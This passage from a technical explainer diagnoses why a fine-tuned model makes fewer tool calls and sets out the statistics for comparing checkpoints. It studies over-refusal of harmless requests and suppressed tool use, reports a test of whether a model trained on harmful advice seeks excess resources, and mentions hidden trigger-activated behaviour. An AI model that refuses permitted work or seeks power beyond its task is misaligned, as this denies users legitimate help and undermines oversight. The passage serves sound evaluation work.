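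The settings include whether the model reasons before it answers. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, then asked whether the model would seek more resources or influence than its task required. With reasoning on, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a version trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning off, it gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often.

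The grader has to stay the same too. If it is a language model, its provider may update it without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) detects such updates by having the current grader repeatedly rescore a fixed set of responses that humans have already scored. Since the responses never change, a shift in the grader's scores must come from the grader. This method detected that a newer version had replaced the grader in all 60 runs.

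The second check is whether the calls are still valid. Counting malformed calls may not be enough, because a model can describe a call in prose without writing one. When Sun and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to reason about whether it needed a tool before acting, it described its intention to call tools but made no valid call on any of 2,250 tasks, and its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%.

Next, the developer counts refusals of harmless requests in both the ordinary groups and the matched one. Rodríguez and colleagues count refusals on grounds of harm separately from statements that the model is unable to do something. This matters here because an assistant that has a working search tool but replies "I can't look that up" hasn't judged the request harmful, and its reply is better evidence of suppressed tool use.

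The fourth check is success on the tasks that need a tool. If success does not fall, the missing calls were probably unnecessary. If it falls, the developer subtracts the refusals and malformed calls to see how much of the drop in success remains.

The fifth check compares each checkpoint's scores with and without tools. It shows whether the missing calls were on tasks the model can solve alone, and whether training has taught it to solve more tasks without tools. MED's gain and harm terms can then separate the answers that tools correct from those they make wrong.

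Finally, the developer tells the model that it must use its tools and checks whether its answers improve. Sun and colleagues tried such an instruction on 450 tasks with three dependent steps each. Llama-3.3-70B's calls rose from 985 to 1,243 and its accuracy from 62.4% to 77.8%, so it had been skipping useful calls. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's calls rose from 1,719 to 2,002, but its accuracy fell from 82.1% to 76.1%.

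The table shows the results that each explanation predicts if it is the only cause.

| Explanation | Original checkpoint, retested | Malformed calls | Refusals of harmless requests | Success on tool-needing tasks | Where calls disappeared | When told to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency gain | As before | As before | As before | Same or higher | Tasks solved without tools, or repeated calls | More calls, no more success |
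| Over-refusal | As before | As before | Higher, especially on matched requests | Lower by the number of refusals | Refused tasks | Mostly still refuses |
| Suppressed tool use | As before | As before | As before | Lower | Tasks failed without tools | Calls return and success recovers |
| Malformed calls | As before | Higher | As before | Lower | Any task | Calls still don't parse |
| Changed tasks or tools | Also makes fewer calls | Same for both checkpoints | Same for both checkpoints | Same for both checkpoints | Same for both checkpoints | Same for both checkpoints |

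### Three verdicts from one log

Suppose the first two checks find nothing. The original checkpoint still makes 4.0 calls per task, and malformed calls are as rare as before. The table gives three possible sets of results for the fine-tuned model on the 1,000 ordinary tasks. All three have 600 rollouts with at least one call, 2,400 calls and 60 refusals, so the log looks the same in each case.

| | Tool-needing tasks with a call | Other tasks with a call | Tool-needing tasks solved | Solved when told to use tools |
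|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 480 | 320 | 432 | 432 |
| Result A | 460 | 140 | 414 | 414 |
| Result B | 290 | 310 | 295 | 414 |
| Result C | 400 | 200 | 372 | 414 |

Of the 30 additional refusals, 20 are on tool-needing tasks. The original model solved 90% of the tool-needing tasks on which it made a call, so refusing those 20 tasks loses about 18 correct answers. In result A, this loss accounts for the whole drop from 432 to 414, so the diagnosis is an efficiency gain with a little over-refusal.

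In result B, the model also answers 170 more tool-needing tasks without a call. It gets 34 of them right, down from about 153. When the developer tells it to use its tools, it recovers all 119 lost answers, so the main cause is suppressed tool use.

Result C is mixed. Suppose that, in rollouts with at least one call, the original model averaged 6 calls on tasks that need a tool and 3.5 on the others, and the fine-tuned model averages 5 and 2. The 1,600 missing calls then divide as follows.

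| Change in result C | Tasks | Calls removed | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now refuses | 30 | 155 | 28 |
| Answers a tool-needing task without a call | 60 | 360 | 42 |
| Answers another task without a call | 110 | 385 | 0 |
| Still uses tools, but with fewer calls | 600 | 700 | 0 |

About 68% of the fall in tool calls is an efficiency gain, 22% is suppressed tool use and 10% is over-refusal. The tool-free test supports the 22% figure if both checkpoints solve about 20% of the tool-needing tasks without tools, because that would mean the model hasn't learned to do without them.

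The remaining two groups show what the extra refusals achieved. Suppose forbidden actions fall from 25 to 10 of the 250 harmful requests. On the matched harmless requests, refusals rise from 20 to 55 and completed tasks fall from 200 to 165. The model then carries out 15 fewer harmful actions, but the extra refusals also account for all 35 of the lost harmless tasks. Going back to the original checkpoint would restore the lost answers, but it would also bring back 1,085 unnecessary calls. It would be better to add training examples in which the model searches on tool-needing tasks and carries out harmless requests that look risky.

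### How many prompts

The number of prompts needed to detect a change from rate p to rate q is approximately

prompts per checkpoint = 2.8² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For refusal rates of 3% and 6%, the result is 7.84 × 0.0855 / 0.0009, or about 750 prompts per checkpoint. A 90% chance of detection would take about 1,000. The change on the matched requests, from 8% to 22%, is larger, so about 100 prompts would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting it.

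The formula assumes independent prompts, so 750 rewordings of 125 questions would provide much less evidence than 750 separate questions. Kaplan wrote six versions of each of 30 questions and treated the 30 questions, not the 180 prompts, as independent. With 35 harmful requests, his test could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points, so finding no significant change on such a small set is very weak evidence that behaviour stayed the same.

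This matters for result C because the verdict depends partly on a finding of no change. On the 400 tool-needing tasks where the model still makes calls, it solves as many as before with fewer calls. Suppose that 20 answers went from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. The difference is zero with a standard error of √40 / 400, or 1.6 points, so the 90% interval extends 2.6 points either side of zero. Kaplan calls this an equivalence bound. The shorter rollouts could still have reduced the number of correct answers by about ten.

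### Comparing the same prompts

Both checkpoints should answer the same prompts and be compared prompt by prompt, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) does this with a version of McNemar's test (1947), which ignores every prompt on which the two models get the same result. If neither model is better, each remaining prompt is equally likely to favour either one.

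Suppose that in the invented case both checkpoints refuse 10 of the 1,000 ordinary tasks, the original alone refuses another 20, and the fine-tuned model alone refuses another 50. The checkpoints then differ on 70 tasks. If fine-tuning had not changed the refusal rate, either checkpoint would be equally likely to be the one that refuses each of these tasks, as in a fair coin toss. The chance of 50 or more heads in 70 fair tosses is about 0.0002, so the rise in refusals is very unlikely to be chance variation in the prompts or responses.

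Pairing also reduces the number of prompts needed. With 70 disagreements per 1,000 prompts, detecting a 3-point rise takes about 610 prompts instead of 750, and with 40 disagreements per 1,000 it takes about 350. Pairing usually helps more when measuring accuracy, because two versions of a model tend to get the same questions right. In an example by Kübler and colleagues, where both models are right about half the time and disagree on 10% of questions, an unpaired analysis overstates the standard error by a factor of 2.2.

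Repeating each prompt also helps, especially for long tasks, where an early difference can change every later call. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 rollouts on a set of coding tasks and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Liu, Qian and colleagues found that scores on the tool-calling benchmark BFCL were stable across random seeds for single-turn tasks but varied by up to about 3% for multi-turn ones.

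*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates that, on a benchmark of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference between two typical models is about 11 points without pairing and 8 with it. Averaging over many attempts at each problem as well reduces this difference to between 2 and 4 points. But more attempts can't compensate for an unrepresentative set of problems, and a training curve can't reveal that fault because every point on it uses the same set.

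### Variation between training runs

The tests compare only two checkpoints, however many prompts the developer uses. To conclude that the new training data caused the change, the developer has to repeat the training with different random seeds. Kaplan also recommends comparing the new model with the same model fine-tuned on harmless data, rather than with the original model, because fine-tuning can itself change refusals.

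The number of runs needed to detect an effect varies widely. In *MLToolBench*, three RL runs with the same recipe had success rates of 46.8%, 48.0% and 48.8%, a standard deviation of 1.0 points. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between seeds exceeded the effect of every change to the data or recipe. The paper estimates that detecting its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per recipe, and that detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. These figures imply a standard deviation of around five points.

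Some metrics vary much more than others across the same runs. Across three seeds in that study, the average length of the reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words, while the share of responses without the required answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. A developer who looked at the length might wrongly expect formatting faults to be as stable. Cao and colleagues found that refusals also vary between seeds, so the 3-point rise in the invented case could be specific to one run.

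### Testing every checkpoint

A developer who tests 20 checkpoints at the 5% level would get at least one false alarm 64% of the time if the tests were independent and nothing had changed. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so the real figure is lower, but probably still well above 5%. One remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. *evalci* (2026) corrects for multiple comparisons on a public leaderboard and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models aren't significant.

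Checking a single test repeatedly as results arrive causes the same problem. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari and Pekelis, 2015) describes it in A/B tests, where people watch a dashboard and decide before the test's planned end. In Li's experiments, an ordinary test repeated after every new observation raised a false alarm in 75% of the data streams where nothing changed.

The test by Richter and colleagues keeps its false-alarm guarantee no matter how often the developer checks the results, because it measures evidence as money won by betting. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and repeatedly bets that the two models behave differently. If they behave the same, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The test therefore raises an alarm at the 5% level when the money reaches 20 units.

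For each prompt, software scores the behaviour of both models between 0 and 1, and the test multiplies the money by

[1 + f(original model's score) − f(new model's score)] / e^tolerance

The function f, a small neural network, determines the bet. Richter and colleagues retrain it after every batch, using only earlier results, so each bet is fixed before its outcome is known.

For refusals, a simple fixed bet is enough. Suppose the money grows by 40% when only the new model refuses, shrinks by 40% when only the original refuses, and otherwise stays the same. With the 50 and 20 disagreements above, it ends at 1.4⁵⁰ × 0.6²⁰, or about 740. If the disagreements come at a steady rate, the money passes 20 after about 450 prompts. With 35 disagreements in each direction, it would shrink to 0.002.

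To ignore rises of up to one point with this bet, the developer sets the tolerance to 0.004. The test then needs about 1,150 prompts to raise the alarm, but only 1,000 are available. Richter and colleagues suggest basing the tolerance on a change the developer already accepts. In one experiment, they used the difference between a model and the same model with different sampling settings.

The guarantee covers repeated looks at one comparison, so a developer who runs separate tests on 20 checkpoints should raise the threshold from 20 to 400 to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. During continuous monitoring, the money may shrink over a long period without change, which makes the test slow to react when a change does occur. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) therefore adds methods for detecting when a change began.

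Richter and colleagues warn that their test isn't designed for highly isolated changes, such as a hidden behaviour that only a rare trigger activates. Li similarly found that a test on all topics together never detected a slight decline in quality on a single topic, while separate tests for each topic did. The developer should therefore test the four groups separately, because averaging across them could hide a large drop in calls on tasks that need tools.
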